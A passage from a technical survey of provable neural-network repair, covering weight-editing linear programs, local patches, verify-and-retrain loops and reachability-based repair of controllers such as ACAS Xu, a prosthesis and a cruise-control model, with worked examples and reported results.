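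The output is an affine function of that layer's weights, for a simple reason. The earlier layers do not change, so the values entering the repaired layer are known numbers. The layer multiplies them by the unknown weights and adds the results. Each later unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, according to a pattern that the repair can't alter, and the later weights are known too. No step multiplies two unknowns. If $\Delta$ is the change to the layer's weights, then

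$$N'(x; \Delta) = N(x) + J_x \Delta,$$

where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. In most networks this formula is only an approximation for small changes, but here it is exact for changes of any size.

Finitely many faulty inputs now give a linear program. If the acceptable outputs for input $x$ satisfy the linear inequalities $A_x y \le b_x$, the repair solves

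$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x\big(N(x) + J_x\Delta\big) \le b_x \;\text{ for every listed } x,$$

using the L1 or L∞ norm. For an image classifier, the inequalities require the correct label to score higher than each of the others. The solver either returns the smallest edit or proves that no edit to that layer's value weights can work, and it takes polynomial time. The method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. The value channel replaces the curve with its tangent at the point where the activation channel is operating.

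### From points to whole regions

For networks with piecewise-linear activations, Sotoudeh and Thakur extend the method to polytopes, which are flat-sided sets containing infinitely many inputs. The algorithm cuts the polytope along the boundaries of the network's linear regions, lists the corners of all the pieces, and repairs the network at those finitely many points. Checking the corners is enough because the activation channel does not change, so the linear regions stay where they were and the repaired network is still affine within each one.

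Suppose the worked network's output must be at most 3.5 for every $x$ from 0 to 3. The linear regions are 0 to 1 and 1 to 3, so the list is 0, 1, 1 and 3. The input 1 appears twice because a decoupled network's output can approach different values from the two sides of 1, and both must satisfy the limit. For example, changing the second unit's constant to −0.5 in the value channel alone makes the output drop from 2 to 1.5 at $x = 1$, because the unit still switches on there but immediately contributes 0.5.

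### Tests on images and aircraft advisories

Sotoudeh and Thakur first repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. They limited it to nine classes, on which it was 93.6% accurate, and then ran it on up to 752 photographs from a collection that such networks often misclassify. It labelled 18.6% of these correctly. They tried the repair on each of ten layers and measured the loss of accuracy on about 500 ordinary images, given below in percentage points.

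| Photographs to fix | Loss, best layer | Time, best layer | Loss, worst layer | Loss, fine-tuning (two settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 min 39 s | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2 min 51 s | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4 min 45 s | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8 min 28 s | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

Every successful repair, like both versions of fine-tuning, fixed all the listed photographs. The choice of layer mattered more than minimality, to which Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the smaller losses. The repair of the worst layer was also minimal for that layer, yet it did far more harm than fine-tuning. They chose the best layer using the same 500 images on which they report its loss, so the result looks slightly better than an owner should expect. Repairing later layers generally did less damage, so an owner could start there. With all 752 photographs,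 seven layers had a repair, two provably had none, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining one.

The second test used a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters, which was 96.5% accurate on clean images and about 20% accurate on images with added fog. Each item in the specification was a line of images running from a clean digit to its foggy version, and every image on the line had to get the same label. A hundred lines produced 16,024 corners. Repairing the second layer took 11 minutes, lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points and raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits by 42.9 points. Repairing the third layer took 18 seconds, lowered clean accuracy by 5.9 points and raised foggy accuracy by 46.0 points.

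Fine-tuning lost 31.4 points of accuracy with one group of settings, but with another it lost 3.2 and gained 60.0, in under two seconds. With well-chosen settings, fine-tuning therefore matched the provable repair on average accuracy. The repair's advantages were that it came with a guarantee for every image on the lines and needed no such settings.

The third test used the ACAS Xu network that Goldberger and colleagues could not finish repairing. The network has 13,350 parameters and takes five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft. The specification covered ten flat slices through the faulty region, with more than 150,000 corners in total. Only the last layer could be repaired, which took 21 seconds. The repair caused no errors on 5,466 sampled inputs the network had handled correctly, and it fixed 94.7% of an equal number of counterexamples outside the specification.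 Fine-tuning caused errors on 650 of the inputs previously handled correctly and had still not fixed its own training points after 78 minutes.

The property in this test allows either of two advisories, and a linear program can't express "either". Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required, at each corner of a region, whichever of the two the old network had ranked higher. This guarantees the property across the region only if all its corners get the same advisory. If the corners differ, a forbidden advisory can still rank highest somewhere between them.

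### Limits of decoupled repair

The number of linear regions restricts polytope repair to small problems. For a network with $m$ units and an $n$-dimensional polytope, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number to grow roughly as $m^n$. By that rule, 300 units give around 90,000 regions in a two-dimensional slice and more than two trillion in a five-dimensional box. This is why the aircraft test covered slices instead of the whole faulty region.

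The repair is guaranteed to be the smallest only for one layer, one norm and one frozen pattern of active units. A smaller repair may exist in another layer, or in the same layer of an ordinary network, where edits can change which units are active. A proof that no repair exists has the same restriction.

Unless the edit is in the last layer, the repaired network is also no longer an ordinary one. It has to run both channels, and its output can jump, as the worked network's does at $x = 1$. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, argue that these jumps rule the method out for robot control. If a sensor reading hovered around 1, the speed command would switch back and forth between 2 and 1.5. In practice, the polytopes have to be lines or flat slices, but the networks can have many inputs. The ACAS Xu network has five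 and the digit classifier has 784, so the paper is wrong to say that the method can't handle networks with more than three.

### Mixed-integer repair of robot controllers

Another way to edit a hidden layer is to have the solver determine which units are active. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit from the repaired layer onwards, with a separate copy for each listed input. The variable sets whether the unit passes on its input or outputs zero. The result is an ordinary continuous network, but the solver may have to search through a huge number of on-and-off patterns.

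They also change the objective, on the grounds that a small change in weights may not preserve performance. With $t_n$ as the original training target for input $x_n$, the repair solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta} \; \sum_n \|N_\theta(x_n) - t_n\|^2 + \delta,$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights of the chosen layer, none of which may move by more than $\delta$, and the specification must hold at every listed input it covers. The squared errors make this a mixed-integer quadratic program. Unlike the purely weight-based methods, it needs some of the original training data. If the chosen layer is the last one, the yes-or-no variables disappear and the problem becomes much easier.

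The 2023 study applied this method to a powered lower-leg prosthesis. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units reads the angles and speeds of the upper and lower leg and sets the angle of the ankle. It had learned by imitating the recorded gait of a healthy person. The researchers imposed three kinds of constraint:

- The ankle angle must stay within a fixed range, so that a sudden large movement doesn't unbalance the wearer or damage the device.
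- The commanded angle must not change faster than a set rate.
- When the thigh is at certain angles, the ankle must avoid a band of angles between 1 and 3 degrees, as a doctor might require to protect a joint.

The last constraint allows angles on either side of the band, so it needs the yes-or-no variables, which an ordinary linear program doesn't have. Each repair used 150 samples and was tested on another 2,000. The first figure in each cell is the share of violations that the method fixed, and the second is the share of test samples that were safe before the repair and unsafe after it. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

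| Constraint | Mixed-integer repair | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of angles | 99%, 0.09% | 97%, 0.95% | 98%, 0.65% |
| Rate of change | 98%, 0.19% | 88%, 2.47% | 98%, 0.28% |
| Forbidden band | 93%, 0.11% | 72%, 0.27% | 76%, 0.12% |

Retraining did nearly as well on the two simpler constraints, so the clearest gain was on the forbidden band. Retraining and fine-tuning also needed someone to supply a safe target angle for each faulty sample.

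The healthy volunteer then walked for ten minutes on the repaired prosthesis, using a frame that fits it to an intact leg. The frame made the gait slower and less even than any in the training data. The commands still stayed between −14 and 24 degrees and within a rate limit of 2 degrees per second. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and did not include the forbidden band.

No edit to the last layer could satisfy either the rate limit or the forbidden band on all the samples, because that layer can only reweight the 32 signals that reach it. Both repairs succeeded when applied one layer earlier. An owner who tries only the last layer, where the mathematics is simplest, may wrongly conclude that a controller cannot be repaired.

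The repairs in the table took between two and eight minutes on average, but the time rises steeply with size. For layers of 256 units and 1,000 samples, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after ten hours and kept its best answer, which satisfied the constraint on every sample, but they had no proof that it was optimal. Editing fewer units reduces the time. In a layer of 64 units, changing only ten took half an hour and gave an objective value of 42.99, compared with six hours and 40.29 for the full layer, though some other choices of units allowed no repair. The guarantee covers only the listed samples, and extending it to a whole region again requires a verifier.

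### Keeping the architecture with a linear program

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid both the second channel and the search through patterns. For each faulty input, they choose in advance which units should be active, usually the same ones as in the old network. They then constrain the linear program so that each of these units receives a total of at least zero and every other unit receives less than zero. If the repair changes only the weights of one layer and the constants of that layer and all later ones, these constraints and the network's output are linear in the unknowns.

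Suppose the repair adds $\Delta$ to the second unit's constant in the worked network. Keeping the unit active at $x = 3$ requires $2 + \Delta \ge 0$, and the specification requires $6 - (2 + \Delta) \le 3.5$. The smallest solution is $\Delta = 0.5$, the same as before, but it is now applied to an ordinary network. The output no longer jumps, but the repair changes it for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where the decoupled version left it unchanged.

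The conditions are sufficient for a repair but not necessary, so this method can miss a repair that exists. It can also find repairs that a decoupled network can't. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs in one linear region, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, whose outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. An affine function's output at 3 is the average of its outputs at 2.5 and 3.5, which here is at most 0.45, so no repair that keeps the region intact can succeed. Choosing different patterns for the three inputs puts a bend between them, which lets the outputs meet all three bounds.

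For a polytope, the program requires all the corners to share one activation pattern. The whole polytope then lies in a single linear region, so repairing the corners is enough. Without this condition, repairing the corners doesn't guarantee that the rest of the polytope meets the specification. In one of their examples, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3, but repairing only the two endpoints gave an output of 0.532 at 2, where the network bends. Their algorithm first edits the earlier layers to remove such bends, then makes a final edit to meet the specification. It doesn't need to count linear regions, but the network loses any useful bends it had inside the polytope. Dividing the polytope into small pieces limits that loss.

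This let Tao and colleagues repair the faulty ACAS Xu network on all inputs covered by five safety properties at once. They divided those inputs into 27,600 pieces and, in 102 seconds, produced a network that provably satisfies all five properties. In a smaller test, they repaired only 24 five-dimensional boxes. That fixed all 169,625 violations sampled outside the boxes, but the network became unsafe on 0.60% of 284 million sampled inputs where it had been safe. The 0.60% counts only safety violations, so it excludes any changes from one safe advisory to another.

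The method also scales to much larger networks. Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152 (60 million parameters) in 49 minutes and VGG19 (144 million) in 61 minutes, so that each correctly classified 50 photographs it had misclassified. Accuracy on 50,000 ordinary images fell by 1.33 percentage points for ResNet152 and 0.72 for VGG19. Decoupled repair ran out of memory on both networks. When the 50 photographs were foggy, the repairs also raised accuracy on the same scenes with more or less fog by 19 and 23 points.

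A lookup table that stores the correct answer for each listed image instantly satisfies the specification but leaves all other outputs unchanged. Weight edits are therefore worthwhile only if they also correct similar inputs. On a small digit classifier, repairing 100 foggy images raised accuracy on 9,000 others by 31.5 points and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 1.3 points. With decoupled repair, the gain was 23.3 points and the loss was 2.1. On a deeper classifier, the gain was only 19.1 points, and the loss on clean digits rose to 2.7.

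### Later methods

More recent work covers a wider range of networks and properties. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) calculate bounds on the outputs over a whole input polytope, as expressions in the new weights. A linear program then searches for weights that keep the bounds within the allowed outputs. Bounds can hold even where the network isn't linear, so the method doesn't need to force each polytope into one linear region. But bounds usually include some outputs that the network never produces, so a failed search doesn't prove that no repair exists. Tao and Thakur tested the method on problems from the annual verification competition, on image classifiers and on BERT, a language network used to classify text as positive or negative.

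*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also uses output bounds, to remove discrimination between similar individuals. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, shows how to repair a newer type of image classifier so that it is guaranteed to label a list of images correctly, again without changing its architecture.

All these methods constrain a network's outputs. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, instead constrain its gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with the input. They applied the method to image classifiers and to the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, where the gradients help explain a model's answers. In a controller, a limit on the gradient would prevent a small change in a sensor reading from causing a large change in the command. They tested this use only on a stand-in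 problem, training a network to approximate a known function.

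## Local patches and verify-and-retrain loops

Editing weights to correct the output on one input usually changes the output on others, because most inputs pass through the same weights. To deal with this, some researchers leave the old weights alone and add a patch that acts only near the fault. Others retrain all the weights, run a verifier on the result, and repeat until the verifier finds no violation.

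### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li take the first approach in their method, REASSURE. It adds a small patch network $h$ to the old network $f$, so the repaired network outputs $f(x) + h(x)$. On the linear region that contains the fault, $h$ equals an affine function $p$ that brings the output within the specification. Outside the region, $h$ quickly falls to zero.

In their network with two hidden units, the output on the faulty region is $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$. It ranges from 0 to 3, but the specification allows at most 2. Multiplying the output by two thirds is enough, which means adding

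$$p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{3}(3x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The largest change is at the corner (1, 1), where the output falls from 3 to 2. Every repair must lower that output by at least 1, so no repair can have a smaller maximum change. Fu and Li print a different patch, $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, which also changes the output by at most 1. But it lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, and the specification does not allow negative outputs.

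In general, a linear program finds the $p$ that minimizes the largest change on the region. It doesn't need a list of the region's corners, so it still works for a digit classifier with 784 inputs.

A support network $g$ confines the patch. It equals 1 throughout the region and falls to 0 within a narrow band outside, which gets narrower as a parameter $\gamma$ increases. If $K$ is at least as large as $|p(x)|$ for every input, the patch is

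$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(p(x) - K(1 - g(x))\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-p(x) - K(1 - g(x))\big).$$

Inside the region, $g = 1$, so $h = p$. In the band outside it, the formula moves $p$ towards zero by $K(1-g)$, but never past it.

In the example, Fu and Li use $\gamma = 10$ and $K = 1$. At (0.5, 1), on the edge of the region, the patch lowers the output from 1.5 to 1.0. At (0.476, 1), the patch has faded out and the output is still 1.476. The repaired network is continuous, unlike a decoupled one, but in this band its output changes about 20 times as fast as it did before the repair. If a sensor reading hovered in this band, the controller's command would swing almost as abruptly as it would with a real jump. A larger $\gamma$ makes the slope steeper.

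### What the patch guarantees

REASSURE is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Completeness is easier to achieve than with weight edits because the method can add new units wherever necessary. REASSURE also limits side effects. Linear regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the specification still do.

The limit on side effects holds only if $\gamma$ is large enough. Fu and Li prove that a suitable value exists but don't say how to calculate it, so an owner would need a verifier to confirm that the chosen value works. The soundness proof also depends on $\gamma$ being large enough, since the repaired network must meet the specification outside the patch too.

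The patch is minimal in that no other correct network that is affine on the faulty region has a smaller maximum change in output. This doesn't limit how many inputs get a different output. In the example, only about 30% of the faulty region's area violated the limit, but the patch changes the output almost everywhere in the region.

When two faulty regions share a border, separate patches would both act on that border. REASSURE therefore applies the first region's patch to both regions, then adds the difference between the two patches on the second region.

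Local patches preserved accuracy well in tests. After they removed 100 watermarks from the digit classifier that Goldberger and colleagues had used, its accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 5.1% after that group's minimal edits to the last layer.

### Repairing a lattice controller

Santa Cruz and colleagues get some of the same locality without adding units by requiring the controller to be a two-level lattice network. This network computes a set of affine functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. Every affine function the controller uses appears as one row of weights in its first layer, so the row that produces a bad command is easy to find.

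Suppose a controller outputs $\max(\min(a, b), \min(c, d))$, where $a = 4$, $b = 6$, $c = 3$ and $d = 7$ at the counterexample. The output is 4, the value of $a$. If it must be at most 2, lowering $a$ to 2 isn't enough, because the output then becomes $\min(c, d) = 3$. The repair must also lower $c$ to 2.

The method solves these two parts as separate convex programs, which a solver can reliably optimize. The first finds the smallest change to the active function that avoids the unsafe set at the counterexample. The second finds the smallest changes to the other functions that let the corrected one determine the output. Both limit the size of the new weights so that a run starting from an already verified set of states can't reach the unsafe set within a fixed number of steps. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may fail to find a repair that exists. Its changes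 can also affect more than one region, since the controller may use the same affine function in several regions.

Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated car whose controller had 10 groups sharing a pool of 50 affine functions. They trained the controller on 1,850 examples, after altering 25 of them so that the car would steer into the unsafe area. The two programs took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds, and the repaired controller avoided the area when starting from the counterexample. The norm of the edited weights rose from 6.5 to 11.0, so the change was not small.

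The test provides little evidence about whether a repair can preserve an existing guarantee. The guarantee covers seven steps of 0.01 seconds each, in which the car travels about 2 centimetres. The verified starting states are more than 2.5 metres from the unsafe area, so any controller would have kept the car safe for that long.

### A fault spread over many regions

Local patches suit faults confined to a small part of the input space. Fu and Li also tried a harder case, a network from HCAS, which is a simplified version of the aircraft system ACAS Xu. The network has three inputs, 125 hidden units and about 3,000 parameters. The specification required it to advise "strong right" whenever an intruder was near and approaching from the left, and the network violated this in 87 linear regions.

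REASSURE repaired all 87 regions in 2.5 seconds and reduced accuracy on the training data from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled repair took 26 seconds and reduced accuracy to 85.6%. When it repaired only 20 or 50 of the regions, it also broke 8% of the regions that had satisfied the mirror-image rule for intruders on the right, while REASSURE broke none.

But each patch added about 66 parameters, so the 87 patches added roughly 5,700, almost twice as many as the original network had. An owner also has to find every faulty region before patching it. Fu and Li could do this with a program that lists all the linear regions, because their network has only three inputs. The five-input ACAS Xu networks may have far too many regions to list.

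The 87 violations probably have something in common, since they all occur in the same kind of encounter. REASSURE can't use that, because its locality guarantee means that patching ten regions leaves the output unchanged in any faulty region that doesn't touch them. If a sensor reads 10% too high, for example, one correction to the network's input weights would fix every region, but REASSURE would need a separate patch for each region where the error causes a violation.

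Another of Fu and Li's experiments suggests that the patches generalise little. They repaired misclassified digits from a test set of 10,000 images and then measured accuracy on the same set. Repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 images raised accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The repaired images alone would account for these gains, so the patches seem to have corrected almost nothing else. By contrast, when Tao and colleagues edited weights to repair foggy digits, the edits also corrected many others. The comparison somewhat favours weight edits, because fog was an obvious common cause of those errors.

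Fu and Li suggest starting the patch at a later layer, where inputs with similar features lie close together. The repair might then extend to similar inputs, but it is no longer local in the original input space. On a version of the image classifier AlexNet, repairing 50 images this way reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while decoupled repair reduced it to 68.9%. Retraining kept accuracy at 82.1% but fixed only 96% of the images.

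### Searching, retraining and checking

Retraining can change the weights that a widespread fault has in common, but it comes with no proof. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, add one by placing a verifier at the end of a loop. They first search for counterexamples with a global optimiser, which is fast but can miss some. They then continue training the network to minimise

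$$L(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\big(0, -s_i(\theta)\big),$$

where $s_i$ scores the output on counterexample $i$ and is negative when that output is unacceptable. The term $L$ is the original training loss, which discourages drift. If the original data are unavailable, the old network's outputs on sampled inputs can replace them. Each penalty weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1 and doubles as long as its counterexample remains.

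Suppose the network outputs 4 where the limit is 3, and $L$ is the square of the change in output. With a penalty weight of 1, training settles at 3.5, which still violates the limit. A weight of 2 brings the output down to 3, and larger weights leave it there, exactly at the limit.

When the search finds no more counterexamples, the verifier checks the network. If it finds one that the search missed, training resumes.

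Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested this on 36 repair problems from ACAS Xu, with a limit of three hours each. In 33 of them, the property was that "clear of conflict" must never be the least recommended advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. They compared their method with minimal last-layer edits and two other tools, nRepair and DL2. nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, and DL2 adds logical constraints to training without a final proof. Since the original data were not public, they measured accuracy as agreement with the old network on uniformly sampled inputs.

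| Method | Problems solved, of 36 | Median agreement with old network | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal last-layer edits | 0 | none | over 3 hours |

SpecRepair preserved behaviour much better than nRepair but took far longer. Of its eight failures, six ran out of time and two ended when the verifier returned "unknown", so those two networks may be safe. One repaired network, an outlier not apparent from the median, agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had changed no more than the others' had. The figure may be a misprint, or many of the network's advisories may have had nearly tied scores.

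### Retraining on the exact unsafe set

A few counterexamples may poorly represent a large set of violating inputs. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues compute the whole set, which is a union of polytopes, each inside one linear region of the network. They use every corner of every polytope as a training example. Its target is the nearest safe output, moved slightly into the safe region. After some training, they recompute the unsafe set and repeat until it is empty.

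They tested two versions on the 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated at least one property. One trains only on the violations, and the other adds a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs. The comparison method, ART, uses an enlarged estimate of what the network can output, which is faster to compute on large input sets. ART can also tighten this estimate.

| Method | Networks repaired, of 35 | Lowest agreement with old network | Mean agreement |
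|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set, no drift penalty | 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Exact set, drift penalty | 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |
| ART | 33 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |

The drift penalty made little difference, even though Yang and colleagues tried six settings for each network and reported the best. Starting from the old weights and taking small steps seems to have limited drift almost as well without it. The precision of the unsafe set mattered more. If the estimate of that set is too large, training may change behaviour that was already safe. In some ART runs, agreement with the old network fell below 20% before recovering.

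For 33 of the networks, the exact method took 66 seconds on average, about the same as ART. Repairing the other two, whose properties cover very large sets of inputs, took two hours and one hour, compared with little more than a minute for ART. SpecRepair produced no certified repair for either of these properties. The overall success rates of SpecRepair and the exact method aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues repaired each network for all its properties at once, while most of SpecRepair's problems involved only one.

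Yang and colleagues also adapted the loop to reinforcement learning, using a simulated rocket that lands on a barge. The specification required the controller to counteract a tilt. They started a new training run from each corner of the unsafe set and penalised unsafe actions. Each of the 15 repairs, five for each of three controllers, took between 5 and 44 minutes and ended with a proof that the property held. Average reward rose in 11 repairs and fell in 4, by at most 16.5%. The proof covers single decisions, so it doesn't rule out a crash that develops over several steps.

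### When the loop stops

If the verifier passes the network, the repair is sound. But the loop might never terminate, and Boetius and colleagues studied when it is guaranteed to. In the version they analyse, each round makes the smallest change that fixes every counterexample found so far, and the verifier then adds the worst remaining counterexample to the list.

If each round finds the smallest change that satisfies the current list of constraints, a loop that stops has found the smallest repair. The list contains only some of the specification's constraints, so satisfying it can't require a larger change than satisfying all of them. If the solution passes the verifier, no smaller repair exists. Training a network usually finds only a local minimum, so SpecRepair and the reachability method don't have this guarantee.

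Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always stops for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU units, under mild conditions on the specification. For neural networks, they prove it can run forever if the specification covers an unbounded set of inputs. They leave open whether it always stops for networks with a bounded set of inputs, which is the most important case in practice and includes ACAS Xu.

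These results assume that the verifier returns the worst counterexample. Most verifiers stop at the first one they find, and then the loop may run forever even for simple models. Suppose a model outputs $b - x$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, the output must not be negative, and the repair may only raise $b$ from 0. The worst counterexample is $x = 1$, which leads to $b = 1$ and ends the loop. But a verifier that stops early might return $x = \tfrac12$, then $\tfrac34$, then $\tfrac78$ and so on. Each repair raises $b$ only as far as the latest counterexample, so $b$ never reaches 1.

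A safety margin prevents this here. If each repair must make the output at least 0.01 on the listed inputs, $b$ rises by more than 0.01 in every round, so the loop ends within 100 rounds.

Boetius and colleagues never saw the loop run forever in their experiments with verifiers that stop early. These verifiers also made repair faster overall on ACAS Xu and a digit classifier. Finding the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but each round took longer.

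### Locating the responsible neurons first

Retraining usually adjusts every weight, even if only a few units cause the fault. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) describes SHARPEN, a method that looks for those units first. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide the credit for a result among the players according to what each one adds, averaged over every possible combination of the others. Exact values would take far too long to compute for a network, so SHARPEN approximates them in one backward pass. It ranks the layers by how abnormal their contributions are, then picks the most suspicious units in the worst layers.

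An evolutionary search then repairs those units. It samples random changes to their weights and shifts its sampling towards the changes that score best. The score combines the remaining violations, lost accuracy, shifts in the units' activations and the size of the weight change. The search needs no gradients, so it isn't limited to particular activation functions.

Locating the fault first made the repairs much more effective. One test used an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes the network give a label chosen by an attacker. The trigger worked on 97% of images before the repair and on fewer than 1% afterwards, while accuracy fell by 0.6%. The same search on randomly chosen units reduced the trigger's success by only 0.5%. In a fairness test, repairing the selected units reduced the measured unfairness by 91%, compared with 36% for random units. Across the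 backdoor tests, locating and repairing the fault took 80 seconds on average.

The backdoor results may be hard to reproduce in practice. Sun and colleagues located the fault by comparing the attacked network with a clean version from before the attack, but an owner who still had that version could restore it instead of repairing the network. SHARPEN also reduced one larger classifier's accuracy by 11%. The architecture-preserving repair of Tao and colleagues reduced the same classifier's accuracy by only 0.1%, though it removed less of the backdoor.

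With SHARPEN, the owner checks on samples that the violation rate is at most $\tau$ and that accuracy has fallen by no more than a set amount. Passing these checks does not prove anything about other inputs. Sun and colleagues did not test the method on ACAS Xu or any other controller. A trigger that still works on nearly 1% of images may be tolerable in an image classifier, but a collision-avoidance network with a similar violation rate would fail its specification, and its owner would still need a verifier even if the measured rate were zero.

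## Repair of controllers whose errors cause harm several steps later

Most methods for provably repairing neural networks constrain individual decisions. When a crash develops over several steps, a repair method must also identify which earlier decision to change, which requires a model of how the environment responds to each action.

### A car that brakes too late

Kresse and colleagues test their repair method on a cruise-control problem in which simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. A car follows another that drives at a constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap between them in metres and $v$ the speed at which the gap closes. The controller chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and full braking lowers $v$ by 10 metres per second at each step, far more than a real car can. At this rate, the gap shrinks by $v^2/200$ metres before it stops closing.

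Suppose the gap is 21 metres and closing at 60 metres per second, and the controller never brakes.

| Time | Gap | Distance needed to stop the gap closing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 21 m | 18 m |
| 0.1 s | 15 m | 18 m |
| 0.2 s | 9 m | 18 m |
| 0.3 s | 3 m | 18 m |

The car crashes before 0.4 seconds have passed. Full braking at 15, 9 or 3 metres is too late. Only the decision at 21 metres can prevent the crash, so a repair that corrects only the last action before impact does not prevent it.

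The states where the gap is too short for the speed form the losing set. An owner who knows this set can again judge each decision separately, by the rule that the controller must never take an action that might lead into the set from outside it. Failing to brake at 21 metres breaks this rule, because the car is inside the losing set 0.1 seconds later. The cruise-control problem has a formula for the losing set, but most systems don't. An algorithm can compute the set quickly in a finite game, but no algorithm can compute it for every continuous system.

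### Why verifiers over-approximate

Even the question of whether a given controller ever reaches an unsafe state is undecidable. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this for an environment that only stores the controller's last output and returns it as the next input.

Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs with two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one unless the counter is zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it ever stops.

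Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that carries out one instruction. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their new values. ReLU units suit this task well. For example, $\max(0, c-1)$ subtracts one from a counter without going below zero, and for whole numbers

$$\max(0, x-\ell+1) - 2\max(0, x-\ell) + \max(0, x-\ell-1)$$

equals 1 if the program is at line $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. The closed loop feeds each output back in, so it runs the whole program. If "unsafe" means reaching the final line, the controller is unsafe exactly when the program stops. Six hidden layers are enough for this, with whole-number weights and a single starting state.

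The proof depends on unlimited time and counters. Over a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can compute the reachable states of such a system exactly, because a ReLU network turns a polytope into finitely many polytopes. Schilling and Zimmermann also describe a broader class of environments, including some models of adaptive cruise control, for which a procedure eventually finds any violation that exists. But if the system is safe, the procedure may run forever, so it can't be relied on to certify safety.

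Practical verifiers enclose the reachable states in a larger set that is easier to compute. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) tightens this enclosure by training controllers that take the same action throughout each cell of a grid. Each cell then has one exact action, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's outputs over a region.

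### How ReachECO finds the decision to change

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, repairs controllers whose errors cause harm several steps later. It alternates between a forward pass that looks for possible violations and a backward search for a decision that would prevent them.

The forward pass begins with boxes that cover all the starting states. For each box, it encloses every state the system might pass through before the next decision and every state it might be in at that decision. It splits the resulting boxes along the cell boundaries so that each has a single action. If the boxes at one step all lie within those of the step before, the system can't reach any new states, and the controller is safe forever.

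A box fails if the system might become unsafe before the next decision or enter a state already known to be losing. At first, the known losing set may contain only the unsafe states themselves. The car example shows what happens next, if each state in it stands for a very small box:

1. The box at 3 metres fails. ReachECO tries the other actions there, but they all lead to a crash.
2. It goes back to the box at 9 metres and looks for two safe steps in a row. There are none.
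3. It goes back to the box at 15 metres and looks for three safe steps. Full braking provides them, with gaps of 9.5, 5 and 1.5 metres, so ReachECO makes this change and resumes the forward pass.
4. The car is now 1.5 metres from the other and still closing at 30 metres per second, so the next step fails.
5. A new search goes back to 21 metres, where full braking stops the gap from closing with 3 metres left.

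The change at 15 metres only delayed the crash. To avoid such changes, ReachECO adds a box to the losing set once it has shown that every action there leads to losing states. Later searches reject any action that might lead into that box.

Because a box may lead to several others, ReachECO accepts an action only if every possible successor also has a safe action, and so on for the required number of steps. Different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO keeps all the safe continuations it has found and passes them to a constraint solver, which tries to resolve every failure with one action per cell. If no choice works, ReachECO traces some of the conflicting failures back another step and searches again. It returns "unknown" if it reaches the starting states without finding a solution.

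The final step turns the new actions into a patch,

$$\pi'(x) = \pi(x) + \sum_q g_q(x)\,\Delta_q,$$

where $\Delta_q$ is the correction for cell $q$, and $g_q(x)$ is 1 inside that cell and 0 outside it. REASSURE's patches fade out over a narrow band, but this one ends exactly at the cell boundary. The controllers in the experiments are circuits built from small lookup tables, so the patch is a further piece of circuit that runs alongside the original without delaying it.

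### What ReachECO guarantees

ReachECO is sound as long as the boxes enclose everything the modelled system can do. The controller it returns keeps that system out of unsafe states for the verified number of steps, or forever if the forward pass stopped finding new states.

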